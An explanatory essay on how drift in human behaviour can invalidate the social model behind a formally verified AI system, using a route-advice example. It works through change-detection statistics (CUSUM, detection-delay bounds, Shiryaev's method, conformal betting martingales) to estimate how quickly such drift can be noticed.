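# Detecting that people's responses have made a verified social model wrong

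## What is a verified social model, and how do people's responses make it wrong?

A social model is a formal model of how people or institutions behave, including how they respond to the actions of a system that deals with them. Traffic planners use such models to predict which road drivers will take, and banks use them to predict which borrowers will repay. A system is *verified* against a social model when its designers have proved that it meets a safety specification, assuming the model is right. People can change their behaviour after the proof is finished, which can make the model wrong. The system itself may cause this change, as when drivers learn which roads it sends people to, or borrowers learn what raises their credit score.

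A model is *stale* if it is still in use after the behaviour it describes has changed. The system keeps acting on a stale model until someone notices. Harm can build up during the *detection delay*, which is the time from the change in behaviour to the alarm. Statisticians, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and control engineers have each worked on some part of this problem, mostly without AI in mind.

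### The three parts of a safety proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme, with three components, for proving AI systems safe. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy, where a policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions. The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number and supplies a certificate that others can audit. The system passes if the number is in a permitted range.

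This calculation uses only the policy and the model, so the verifier's guarantee is only as good as the model, as Dalrymple and colleagues say in their definition. They also require the model to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification. For a system that deals with people, those effects include people's reactions. A model that leaves them out fails this requirement, but that does not refute the scheme. Building a model that meets the requirement is difficult, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor.

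They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply, and it is useful because engineers can check explicit assumptions against what people actually do.

### The routing example

Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 drivers an hour to leave their usual road, which crosses a bridge, and take another route. The bridge can carry 450 of them an hour, a limit that allows for hourly chance variation, and every other bridge has capacity to spare. In the social model, 60% of drivers comply, which leaves 400 cars on the bridge. The safety specification is that no bridge carries more than its limit. The proof that the system meets this specification holds if at least 55% of drivers comply.

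Then drivers learn that the alternative route is slow, and compliance falls to 50%, so 500 cars an hour now cross the bridge. The system still gives the same advice, and an auditor checking every line of the certificate would find no mistake.

In the example, the recommended route always differs from the driver's default route, so each trip shows whether the driver followed the advice. In real traffic, the two can coincide. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) treats a driver who declines the advice as taking a default route. When that is also the recommended route, the planner sees the trip but cannot tell whether the driver meant to follow the advice.

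*Day-to-day dynamic traffic assignment model with variable message signs* (2018) helps to judge how plausible the fall in compliance is, because it makes compliance depend on drivers' experience. A logit formula converts the advantage drivers expect from following the sign instead of ignoring it into a compliance rate. In the formula's standard form, the rate is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the perceived advantage. A rate of 60% corresponds to d = 0.41, 55% to d = 0.20, and 50% to d = 0. On these assumptions, compliance falls to 50% once drivers conclude that the advice gains them nothing, but the proof has already failed by the time about half of the original advantage has gone.

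There is less direct evidence from drivers. *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024) studied real-time advice in a driving simulator, and 8 of 16 participants said they would ignore the advice in some form because they had lost trust in it. One expected to stop listening after two minutes on a real road. These stated intentions from 16 people make the reaction believable, but they don't show how large it would be.

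### Monitors, backups and sets of behaviours

In case a model turns out to be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, or the relevant aspects of it, to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". Operators might watch for signs that the model is inaccurate and disable the system if they find any. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be safely disabled, so they need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. In their self-driving example, runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about the operating environment still hold, and the car takes backup action if they do not. The backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions. They also suggest authorising a system only for a limited period at a time. They don't specify which signs to look for in people's behaviour, or how long those signs take to appear.

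In more recent work on driving, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety conclusions depend on assumptions the system has to monitor as it runs, and that better-calibrated probabilities cannot repair a model with a missing variable. If the routing model has no term for drivers' memory of slow trips, a tighter confidence interval around 60% would not fix this. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a position paper with a further aim, which is to interleave learning with verification so that an agent could detect and correct departures from its specification as it goes.

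For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose *nondeterminism*, in the computer science sense. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what each person will do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. In the routing example, the designers could replace 60% with the range from 55% to 100%, and the proof would still hold.

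People's responses can now vary within the range without making the model wrong, but the system has to be safe everywhere in the range. If the designers extend it down to 40%, the bridge needs room for 600 cars. If they extend it to zero, the bridge must cope with every driver ignoring the advice, and the advice then contributes nothing to the proof. For the advice to contribute, the range has to exclude some of what people might do, so their responses can still fall outside it.

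### A small error rate over a long run

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how the guarantee could account for uncertainty about the model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.37. If a step is an hour of route advice, 1,000 steps is about six weeks. To keep the guarantee at 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The 0.37 is a lower bound, since a wrong model does not always lead to a breach, but it is too low to give much assurance.

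The footnote uses one upper bound on ε for the whole run. If acting raises ε, the guarantee becomes the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), where εᵢ is the probability that the model fails at step i, given that it has held until then. Suppose a few more drivers learn about the slow route from each hour of advice, and this adds one millionth to ε. After 1,000 hours, ε has risen from 0.001 to 0.002, and the guarantee over the whole run has dropped from 0.37 to 0.22. If each hour adds one hundred-thousandth instead, ε ends at 0.011 and the guarantee is about 0.002.

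The footnote is still strictly correct, because one could set ε to the highest value it ever reaches. But someone would have to know that value in advance, and data from before deployment can't show a reaction that only deployment causes. The value also depends on the policy. Advice that sends drivers on longer detours may exhaust their goodwill sooner, so a verifier that uses the same ε for two policies may rank them wrongly.

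This kind of error also persists. Drivers who have given up on the advice this hour will probably ignore it in the next hour too. The formula gives only the chance of getting through n steps without a first failure. The amount of harm that follows a first failure depends on the detection delay.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described the same problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He examined models that predict the next state of the economy from its present state, the government's policy and a set of parameters estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by changing the policy in a simulation while holding the parameters fixed. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, such as how much households spend and firms invest, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect, so it changes the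 decisions and therefore the parameters. A model can forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies, so its forecasting record is not evidence that it can compare them. Lucas proposed treating the parameters as a function of the policy and estimating that function. He had some hope that this would work where governments announce their rules and people understand them, but very little where policy changes without a discernible pattern.

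The 60% in the routing example is the kind of parameter Lucas had in mind. A better model would give compliance as a function of the advice policy, but its designers would have to estimate that function from policies already tried and extrapolate to the new one. Errors in that extrapolation can also bias the choice of plan. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour the actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A system searching for the best routing plan would tend to find the one for which the model most overstates compliance.

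### Kinds of change

In machine learning, *concept drift* means any change over time in the process that generates the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied predictions that influence the outcome they predict, and called them performative. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to data streams. *Performative drift* is change caused by the deployed system's predictions or actions. *External drift*, which the 2024 paper calls intrinsic, is change that would have happened anyway.

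When drivers try the alternative route on the system's advice, find it slow and stop complying, the drift is performative. If a festival fills the town with visitors who never follow route advice, the drift is external. Compliance may fall to 50% in either case, and both kinds of drift can happen at once. Gower-Winter and colleagues stress that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart and that doing so takes a test built for the purpose. The difference matters because operators can fit a new model and carry on after external drift, but after performative drift the advice based on the new model may shift behaviour again.

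Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a model that fits the behaviour it causes. They call this performative stability. It concerns predictive loss and does not guarantee safety. For example, a routing model retrained to expect 50% compliance could be stable, and would correctly predict 500 cars on the bridge.

Some harmful responses do not show up as prediction errors. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff act on the warning and prevent the readmission. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient's death then matches the prediction, so a monitor that only compares predictions with outcomes would detect no error.

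Change can also be sudden or gradual. Lucas gave an example of each. A tax surcharge the government announces as temporary immediately makes people spend a larger share of their disposable income, while the relation between inflation and unemployment worsened only after the models had forecast inflation roughly right for a time. In the routing example, a radio report about the slow route might cut compliance from 60% to 50% overnight. If word spreads from driver to driver, compliance might fall by a quarter of a percentage point a day. It would then pass 55% after 20 days and reach 50% after 40, and for the first 20 days the model would be stale while the proof still held.

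### Misfit and invalidation

A stale model is therefore not always dangerous. *Invalidation* is a change in behaviour large enough to break an assumption of the safety proof. A smaller change is misfit, which makes the model wrong but leaves the proof valid.

| Actual compliance | Cars on the bridge per hour (limit 450) | Model (60%) | Proof (needs 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | wrong | intact |
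| 60% | 400 | right | intact |
| 57% | 430 | wrong | intact |
| 54% | 460 | wrong | invalidated |
| 50% | 500 | wrong | invalidated |

The size of a change in compliance is a poor guide to whether it breaks the proof. A rise from 60% to 70% leaves the proof intact, but an equally large fall to 50% breaks it, as does a much smaller drop from 57% to 54%. A monitor that tests only whether compliance is still 60% will raise alarms that are statistically correct but irrelevant to safety. It is better to test whether compliance is still above 55%, though near 55% the monitor has to distinguish rates that look almost alike in the data.

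Invalidation removes the reason for believing the system is safe, but the system may still be safe. On a quiet Sunday with 700 drivers an hour, 50% compliance puts 350 cars an hour on the bridge, well under the limit. On a weekday with 1,000 drivers an hour, it puts 50 cars too many on the bridge every hour, so if detection takes ten such hours, there will be 500 crossings above the limit.

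## How soon can any detector notice that behaviour has changed?

When compliance in the routing example falls from 60% to 50%, the bridge carries 50 cars too many every hour until someone notices. A monitor could raise the alarm at the first driver who ignores the advice, but four in ten drivers ignored it even before compliance fell. If the monitor waits for more evidence, it gives fewer false alarms, but more excess cars cross in the meantime. *Quickest change detection* is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. One of its results is a limit on how fast any detector can be.

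Change detection began in factory quality control. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to Shewhart, whose rule raised an alarm as soon as one measurement fell outside fixed limits. The rule ignores all earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. It would be useless for single drivers, because each one either complies or doesn't, and both outcomes occur every minute.

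In the standard set-up, observations arrive one at a time. They are independent draws from a distribution f₀ until some unknown moment, and from another distribution, f₁, after that. In the routing example, each observation is one driver's response, and the probability that a driver complies is 0.6 under f₀ and 0.5 under f₁.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The *average run length* is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The operator chooses a minimum for it, γ, then looks for the fastest detector that meets it. A false alarm can still come sooner than γ. For the detectors in this section, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, so an average run length of 365 days leaves a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. At 10,000 days, the chance is under 4%.

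Delay is harder to define because it depends on when the change comes. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no detector with a given average run length is fastest for every possible moment of change. Statisticians therefore compare detectors by their worst-case delay, which has two common definitions. In both, T is the time of the alarm and ν is the time of the first changed observation.

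- Gary Lorden (1971) took the worst moment of change and also the worst possible data before it: the largest value, over all ν and all histories x₁, …, x_{ν−1}, of the expected delay (T − ν)⁺ given that history. The superscript means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay.
- Moshe Pollak (1985) took the worst moment of change but averaged over the earlier data, provided that they had not already set off an alarm: the largest value, over all ν, of the expected T − ν given that T ≥ ν.

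Lorden's version of the delay covers cases such as an unusually obedient run of drivers just before the change, which leaves the detector with no accumulated evidence. His delay is never shorter than Pollak's.

### The CUSUM recursion

E. S. Page introduced the best-known detector, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It keeps one number, W, which starts at zero. After each observation xₙ, it does three things:

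1. It computes the evidence in the observation, ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)). This is positive if the observation is more probable under the new behaviour than under the old.
2. It adds this to W, and sets W back to zero if the result is negative. In symbols, Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))}.
3. It raises the alarm if W has passed a threshold b.

In the routing example, a driver who ignores the advice adds ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 to W, and a driver who complies adds ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182. If two drivers ignore the advice and the next three comply, W goes to 0.223, 0.446, 0.264, 0.082 and then back to zero. Starting from zero, W would reach a threshold of 9.21 and set off an alarm if 42 drivers in a row ignored the advice. In practice, the alarm comes from a long stretch in which drivers ignore the advice somewhat too often.

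Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the recursion from a larger calculation, which adds up the evidence from every possible starting point to the present and takes the largest total, because the time of the change is unknown. Each new observation adds the same term to all the totals, so the detector only needs to update the largest. If that total turns negative, the older data are evidence against a change, and the detector does better to start afresh.

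While 60% of drivers comply, the evidence averages −0.0201 per response, and W keeps falling back to zero. At 50% it averages +0.0204, and W climbs. This second average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new behaviour from the old:

I = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

A threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. Each return of W to zero starts a new attempt to reach the threshold. When nothing has changed, the chance that any one attempt reaches it is at most 1/γ. A false alarm therefore takes at least γ attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one observation. Most attempts last longer, so the guarantee is conservative.

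Because the reset keeps W from falling below zero, a change is hardest to detect when it occurs while W is zero, as it is at the start of monitoring. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) use this in *Quickest Change Detection* to show that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the same under Lorden's definition and Pollak's.

### The limit on speed

For large γ, the worst-case delay of any detector with an average run length of at least γ is at least about

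ln γ / I.

Lorden proved this for his own measure of delay in 1971, and showed that CUSUM reaches the limit as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result for every γ. If the threshold makes CUSUM's average run length exactly γ, no other detector has a shorter worst-case delay by Lorden's measure. Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound in 1998 to Pollak's milder measure and to dependent observations.

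Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch Lai's version of the proof, which relies on the fact that a detector that rarely gives false alarms must need strong evidence before it raises an alarm. The proof divides time into blocks of m observations. If the average run length is at least γ, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm is at most m/γ, given no earlier alarm. If the chance were higher in every block, the first false alarm would come sooner than γ observations on average.

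Now let behaviour change at the start of that block. An alarm within it has to rest on either little evidence or much evidence.

- Data that carry evidence of at most c are at most eᶜ times as probable after a change as without one. An alarm on such data therefore has a probability of at most eᶜ × m/γ, which is tiny if c is sufficiently far below ln γ.
- To get evidence above c, the detector needs enough data. On average m observations supply evidence of m × I. If m is, say, a tenth less than ln γ / I, they will rarely supply as much as ln γ, or even slightly less.

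An alarm inside the block is therefore unlikely either way, and the delay is usually at least m. The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to CUSUM.

The delay is much more sensitive to the divergence than to the false-alarm rate. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 to the numerator, which in the routing example lengthens the delay by about 113 responses. But if compliance fell by 5 points instead of 10, the divergence would drop to about a quarter and the delay would be about four times as long. Halme and Koivunen checked the effect of the false-alarm rate by simulating a shift of half a standard deviation in a normally distributed signal. CUSUM's worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, by 8 observations per unit, as theory predicts.

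### Drivers who decide independently

For γ = 10,000 responses, the formula gives ln 10,000 / 0.0204, or about 451 responses. At 1,000 drivers an hour, that takes 27 minutes.

However, 10,000 responses is only ten hours of traffic, and few operators would accept false alarms that often. Suppose the advice runs for ten hours a day and the operator wants 10,000 days between false alarms. The average run length γ is then 100 million responses, 10,000 times as long as before, but the delay only doubles, to about 902 responses, or 54 minutes.

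These are first-order approximations for large γ, and here they are too high. The proof assumes that m is negligible compared with γ, but several hundred responses are not negligible compared with 10,000. With CUSUM, a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 gives an average run length of around half a million responses, far more than the 10,000 the operator asked for. A lower threshold would meet that requirement and raise the alarm sooner.

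A standard correction treats W as a continuous random motion. The delay is then about (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)/I, where b solves eᵇ − b − 1 = γI. For γ = 10,000 responses, b = 5.35 and the delay is about 213 responses, less than half the first-order figure of 451. Since CUSUM with this tuning is optimal, 213 is the better estimate of the true limit.

### Drivers who follow the same news

The calculation so far assumes that each driver decides independently, but a radio report or a popular post can sway thousands of drivers on the same morning. Suppose instead that the choices of any two drivers on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, and that choices on different days are independent.

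If p is the average compliance rate, ρ the correlation and n the number of drivers in a day, the variance of the day's compliance rate is

p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term in the brackets approaches zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is about 0.048 whether the operator counts ten thousand drivers or ten million, so the standard deviation is about 22 percentage points.

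The useful observation is now a day's compliance rate. If we treat it as normally distributed with the same variance before and after the change, the divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, or 0.1² / (2 × 0.048) = 0.104 per day. This model is rough, since a rate must stay between 0 and 1, but it gives the right order of magnitude. For γ = 10,000 days, the first-order delay is ln 10,000 / 0.104, or about 88 days. An operator who accepts one false alarm a year (γ = 365 days) still waits about 57 days.

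| Drivers | Average run length γ | First-order delay | Delay with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10,000 responses (ten hours) | 451 responses (27 minutes) | 213 responses (13 minutes) |
| Independent | 10,000 days | 902 responses (54 minutes) | 663 responses (40 minutes) |
| Correlation 0.2 | 365 days | 57 days | 27 days |
| Correlation 0.2 | 10,000 days | 88 days | 57 days |

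The correction shortens the delays, but the gap between minutes and weeks remains. When the correlation ρ between drivers is 0.2, a day's traffic of 10,000 drivers provides about as much information as five independent drivers, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. A social system that collects millions of records a day can still be slow to detect a change, because detection is limited by the amount of independent information per day.

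A correlation of 0.2 is strong. The daily rate would fall below 55% on about two days in five without any lasting change, so the routing proof would have to be about average compliance, and the bridge would need room for bad days. Weaker correlations also matter. The first-order delay for γ = 10,000 days is about 22 days at a correlation of 0.05 and between four and five days at 0.01.

An operator who overlooks the correlation between drivers would get frequent false alarms. Suppose the response-by-response CUSUM, with its threshold of 9.21, runs on a day when bad news has cut compliance to 40%. W would rise by 0.061 per response and pass the threshold in about nine minutes. A similar false alarm would occur on most days when compliance fell below 55%. As a result, the operator would get a false alarm every two or three days, instead of the one in about half a million responses, or 50 days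 of traffic, that this threshold gives when drivers act independently.

Lai's theorem covers this case in principle. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the bound has the same form for dependent observations, as long as the average evidence per observation converges to a fixed number, which then replaces I. To raise that number, the operator has to find information that the shared news does not affect in the same way. Data on drivers in a town with different news would help, and so would a record of the news itself, if the operator could estimate its effect and subtract it. If the news affects drivers for a week instead of a day, even successive days are no longer independent, and detection is slower still.

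### When the old and new behaviour are uncertain

Basic CUSUM requires the exact distributions before and after the change, f₀ and f₁. Wang and Xie point out that it is no longer optimal when either is wrong, and that the loss depends on the size of the error. One option is to set f₁ to the distribution that the smallest change worth detecting would produce.

In the routing example, uncertainty about f₀ can make false alarms more frequent. The proof holds for any compliance of at least 55%, so a fall from 60% to 57% is misfit, and an alarm about the safety proof would be false. But W falls back to zero less strongly at 57% than at 60%, so with a threshold of 9.21, the average run length drops from around half a million responses to about 11,000. At exactly 55%, where the proof still holds, it is only about 2,000 responses, or two hours of traffic.

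Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the speed limit to this kind of problem. The old behaviour may be any member of a set P, and the average run length must be at least γ for every member of the set. The new behaviour Q is unknown too. For large γ, the delay in Pollak's sense is then at least about

ln γ / KL_inf(Q, P),

where KL_inf is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from any member of P. The detector has to rule out the permitted behaviour that most resembles the new one. Their proof uses the block argument above, applied to that closest member. They also construct a detector that reaches the limit when observations are bounded and the question is whether their mean has risen above a fixed level. The question of whether more than 45% of drivers ignore the advice has this form.

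If P contains every compliance rate from 55% upwards, the member closest to a new rate of 50% is 55%, so the divergence per response is 0.0050 instead of 0.0204. With γ = 10,000 days and independent drivers, the first-order delay rises from 54 minutes to about 3.7 hours. A fall to 54% also breaks the proof, but the divergence is then only 0.0002, so the delay is about 91 hours of traffic, or nine days.

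The bound assumes independent observations, so when drivers are correlated, one has to apply it to whole days. The shift from 55% to 50% then gives a divergence of 0.026 per day. With γ = 10,000 days, the first-order delay is about 354 days, which the correction reduces to about 176. An operator checking whether the safety proof still holds, rather than only whether compliance is still 60%, may therefore have to wait half a year to find out.

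### A prior for the time of change

Albert Shiryaev developed a different theory in the 1960s, in which the time of change is random with a known distribution. In his basic version, if the change has not yet happened, it has the same probability ρ of happening at each step. (This ρ is unrelated to the correlation above.) The operator sets a limit α on the *probability of false alarm*, the chance that the alarm comes before the change, and minimises the average delay within that limit.

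The optimal rule tracks the probability p that the change has already happened, and raises an alarm when p reaches a threshold. Before each observation, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may come at that step. Bayes' rule then updates p using the observation. A threshold of 1 − α is enough to keep the probability of a false alarm within the limit α.

For small α, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the average delay as about

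|ln α| / (I + |ln(1 − ρ)|).

The prior thus speeds up detection as though each observation carried a little extra evidence. If the operator with correlated drivers expects a change once in 100 days on average and accepts a 1% chance of false alarm, the formula gives a delay of about 40 days. Like the other formulas, it overestimates the delay when the limit on false alarms is loose. In simulations that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, a more refined version predicted a delay of 10.3 observations when the false-alarm probability was about 12%, but the actual average was 6.9. When the probability was about 6 in a million, it predicted 30.2 and the actual average was 27.6.

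Shiryaev averaged the delay over possible times of change, whereas Lorden and Pollak took the worst case. Halme and Koivunen compared the approaches with all detectors tuned to an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the very beginning, but Shiryaev's detector was faster for later changes.

For social models, the prior for the time of change is hard to find. If the system's own advice drives people away, the time of change depends on what the system has done and how people have responded so far. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, say they know of no optimality results for an arbitrary prior that depends on the observations. A prior taken from past changes in compliance would also come from periods with different advice, which is the problem Lucas found in economic models.

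### False alarms over a whole deployment

Even a good detector will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Huang and Veeravalli (2025) note in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* that for CUSUM with a constant threshold, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the monitoring period grows. This matters if each alarm shuts down a service or switches it to a costly fallback.

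They instead limit the probability δ of any false alarm during the whole period. They also replace average delay with *latency*, the time within which the detector catches a change with a chosen high probability. Their version of CUSUM slowly raises its threshold, which at step n is ln(ζ(r) nʳ/δ), where r is a constant above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/iʳ over all positive whole numbers i.

With r = 2 and δ = 5%, the threshold after 365 days is 15.3, compared with a fixed threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21. In the example with correlated drivers, W would take about 147 days to reach 15.3 at its average rate after the change. In their analysis, both the lower limit on latency and this detector's latency grow with the logarithm of the deployment's length. The operator can therefore keep the chance of any false alarm low over many years, but changes that happen later take longer to detect.

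### Late and revised data

These delays exclude the time that observations take to reach the detector. If each day's figures arrive 14 days late, detection takes 14 days longer. With independent drivers, this lag would be nearly all of the time to detection, because the statistical delay is less than an hour. With correlated drivers and γ = 10,000 days, the lag would increase the first-order delay from 88 days to 102.

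Some figures arrive early but change later, as missing records come in or someone corrects errors. The operator can wait for the final figure and accept the full lag, or use the provisional one and accept more noise. Suppose a provisional compliance rate is available at once and differs from the final rate by an independent random error with a variance of 0.012. The total variance rises from 0.048 to 0.060, the divergence falls to 0.083 per day, and the first-order delay is about 111 days. Waiting two weeks for the final figures is then quicker. If the error variance were only 0.004, the delay with provisional figures would be about 96 days, and using them would be better.

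Revisions will tend in one direction if drivers who ignore the advice are slower to show up in the records. Provisional compliance will then look too high, and a real fall will be partly hidden until the corrections arrive. The operator can allow for this by comparing provisional figures with earlier provisional figures, not with final ones. This works only while the reporting process stays the same, because a change in how quickly records arrive would look like a change in what drivers do.

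## Can a model be tested without knowing what the new behaviour will look like?

CUSUM compares two distributions, so its designer has to specify the new behaviour as well as the old. Drivers who lose trust in route advice might ignore all of it, or only the advice to take long detours, and nobody can list every reaction in advance. Some tests, which are based on betting, need no description of the new behaviour, and a few need no description of the old behaviour either.

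### Betting against the model

Suppose a bettor doubts that 60% of drivers comply. She starts with one unit of money and stakes it on each driver in turn, at odds that are fair if the 60% is right. Her wealth changes by a factor of 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, when a driver complies and 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, when a driver ignores the advice. While 60% comply, the average factor is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. Her running wealth is a *test martingale*, and a large value is evidence against the 60%. After compliance falls to 50%, the logarithm of her wealth rises by 0.0204 per response on average. At that rate, her wealth reaches 100 after about 226 independent responses (ln 100 / 0.0204).

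The operator raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the chance that this ever happens is at most α, a result Jean Ville published in 1939. For example, suppose α is 0.01 and she stops as soon as she has 100 units. Fair bets leave her expected wealth at no more than 1 unit, so her chance of reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. This holds however many bets she makes, so the operator may check her wealth after every driver.

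Ordinary tests can exceed their stated error rate when they are rechecked as data arrive. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated yes-or-no data with a probability of 0.6, as in the routing example. A standard lower confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10% kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they rechecked it as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the chance that it had failed at least once soon passed 10%. A bound built from bets stayed within 10% in both cases.

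The bettor's odds still rely on a guess that compliance will fall to 50%. If it rose to 70% instead, she would lose money. She can insure against a wrong guess by dividing her unit equally among ten bettors with different guesses. Their combined wealth is at least a tenth of what the best of them would have had with the whole unit, so it reaches 100 by the time the best bettor has multiplied its stake by 1,000. If one of the ten guesses is 50% and compliance does fall to that rate, this takes about 338 responses, a modest increase over the 226 needed when the new rate is known in advance.

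### Bets on ranks

The odds also depend on the old rate of 60%. The bettor can avoid relying on that rate by betting on ranks. The operator gives each observation a score for how strange it is, such as the share of drivers who ignored the advice that day. The *conformal p-value* of a new day is the share of all days so far, including the new one, with a higher score, with ties broken at random. If only one of the 19 earlier days had a higher score than day 20, day 20's p-value is a random number between 1/20 and 2/20.

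If the days are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, day 20 is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of daily compliance. Vladimir Vovk's *conformal test martingale* bets on these p-values. The bettor chooses a non-negative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and each p-value multiplies her wealth by f(p). If f(p) = 1.5 − p, a strange day with p = 0.1 multiplies her wealth by 1.4, and an ordinary day with p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged. If the alarm is raised when her wealth reaches 1/α times its starting value, the probability of a false alarm is again at most α.

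This method checks only whether behaviour has changed since monitoring began. If compliance was 50% from the first day, every day looks like the others and her wealth never grows, although the model was wrong all along.

### Why older versions are slow

A bettor who starts on the first day loses money until behaviour changes. In the first example, the logarithm of her wealth falls by 0.0201 per response while compliance is 60%. If compliance drops to 50% after 10,000 responses, or ten hours, her wealth will have fallen to e⁻²⁰¹. She then needs about 10,100 more responses to reach 100, a delay about as long as the period before the change.

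Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that Vovk's method can have the same defect. In one of their examples, the betting function matches the new behaviour exactly, but if the change comes after T observations and there has been no false alarm, the detection delay is almost certain to exceed 0.09T when T is large.

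Their remedy is to start a new bettor at every observation, so that one starts just after the change and has no earlier losses to recover. The bettors share the initial unit, which keeps the overall false-alarm probability within α. If the one who starts at observation k gets a share proportional to k^(−1.1), the bettor who starts after 10,000 responses has about four millionths of a unit. Her wealth grows exponentially after the change, so in the routing example she reaches 100 after about 840 responses, or 50 minutes, instead of ten hours. With slightly better shares, the delay for large T is about ln T / I, where I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, to first order, no detector with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter delay.

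An operator who prefers to set a minimum average run length γ can give every bettor a full unit and raise the alarm when their combined wealth reaches γ. This combined wealth is an *e-detector*. If no change occurs, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations up to that time, so the average run length is at least γ. The chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ, and the delay is about ln γ / I, as with CUSUM.

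Vovk had already adapted CUSUM to conformal bets by dividing current wealth by its lowest earlier value. This cancels the earlier losses when there is one suitable betting function, but it can be slow to detect a change when there are two. In an example from Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the change comes after √γ observations and the delay is at least proportional to √γ. Before the change, the function that suits the new behaviour loses money faster than the other, so it holds a tiny share of the total when the change comes. Dividing by an earlier total does not restore that share, whereas a new bettor splits the money between the functions afresh.

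Their optimality proof covers a version that also learns what to bet on. It builds a histogram of the ranks in each short block of data. In the next block, it moves the positions that have become common to the top of the ranking, so it only has to bet on high positions. However, their formula for the number of bins gives a single bin unless ln γ is at least 256 (γ above 10¹¹¹). If the operator limits the false-alarm probability instead, the logarithm of the elapsed time has to be that large. A histogram with one bin is flat and leaves every rank where it was, so at any practical setting the detector bets on high values of the original score and misses a change that only lowers it. An operator who scores days by the share of drivers ignoring the advice would catch a fall in compliance but not a rise. That is enough to protect the bridge, but the operator must know in advance which direction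 is dangerous.

### The restarted detector in simulations

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated a simpler version with a fixed score and one betting function, 0.15p^(−0.85). The data were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean jumped from 0 to 1.2 after T observations. They ran 50 streams for each T, with α = 5%, and stopped each stream after 6T observations. In the median delay, a missed change is treated as a delay of 5T.

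| Observations before the change (T) | Changes detected without restarts | Changes detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

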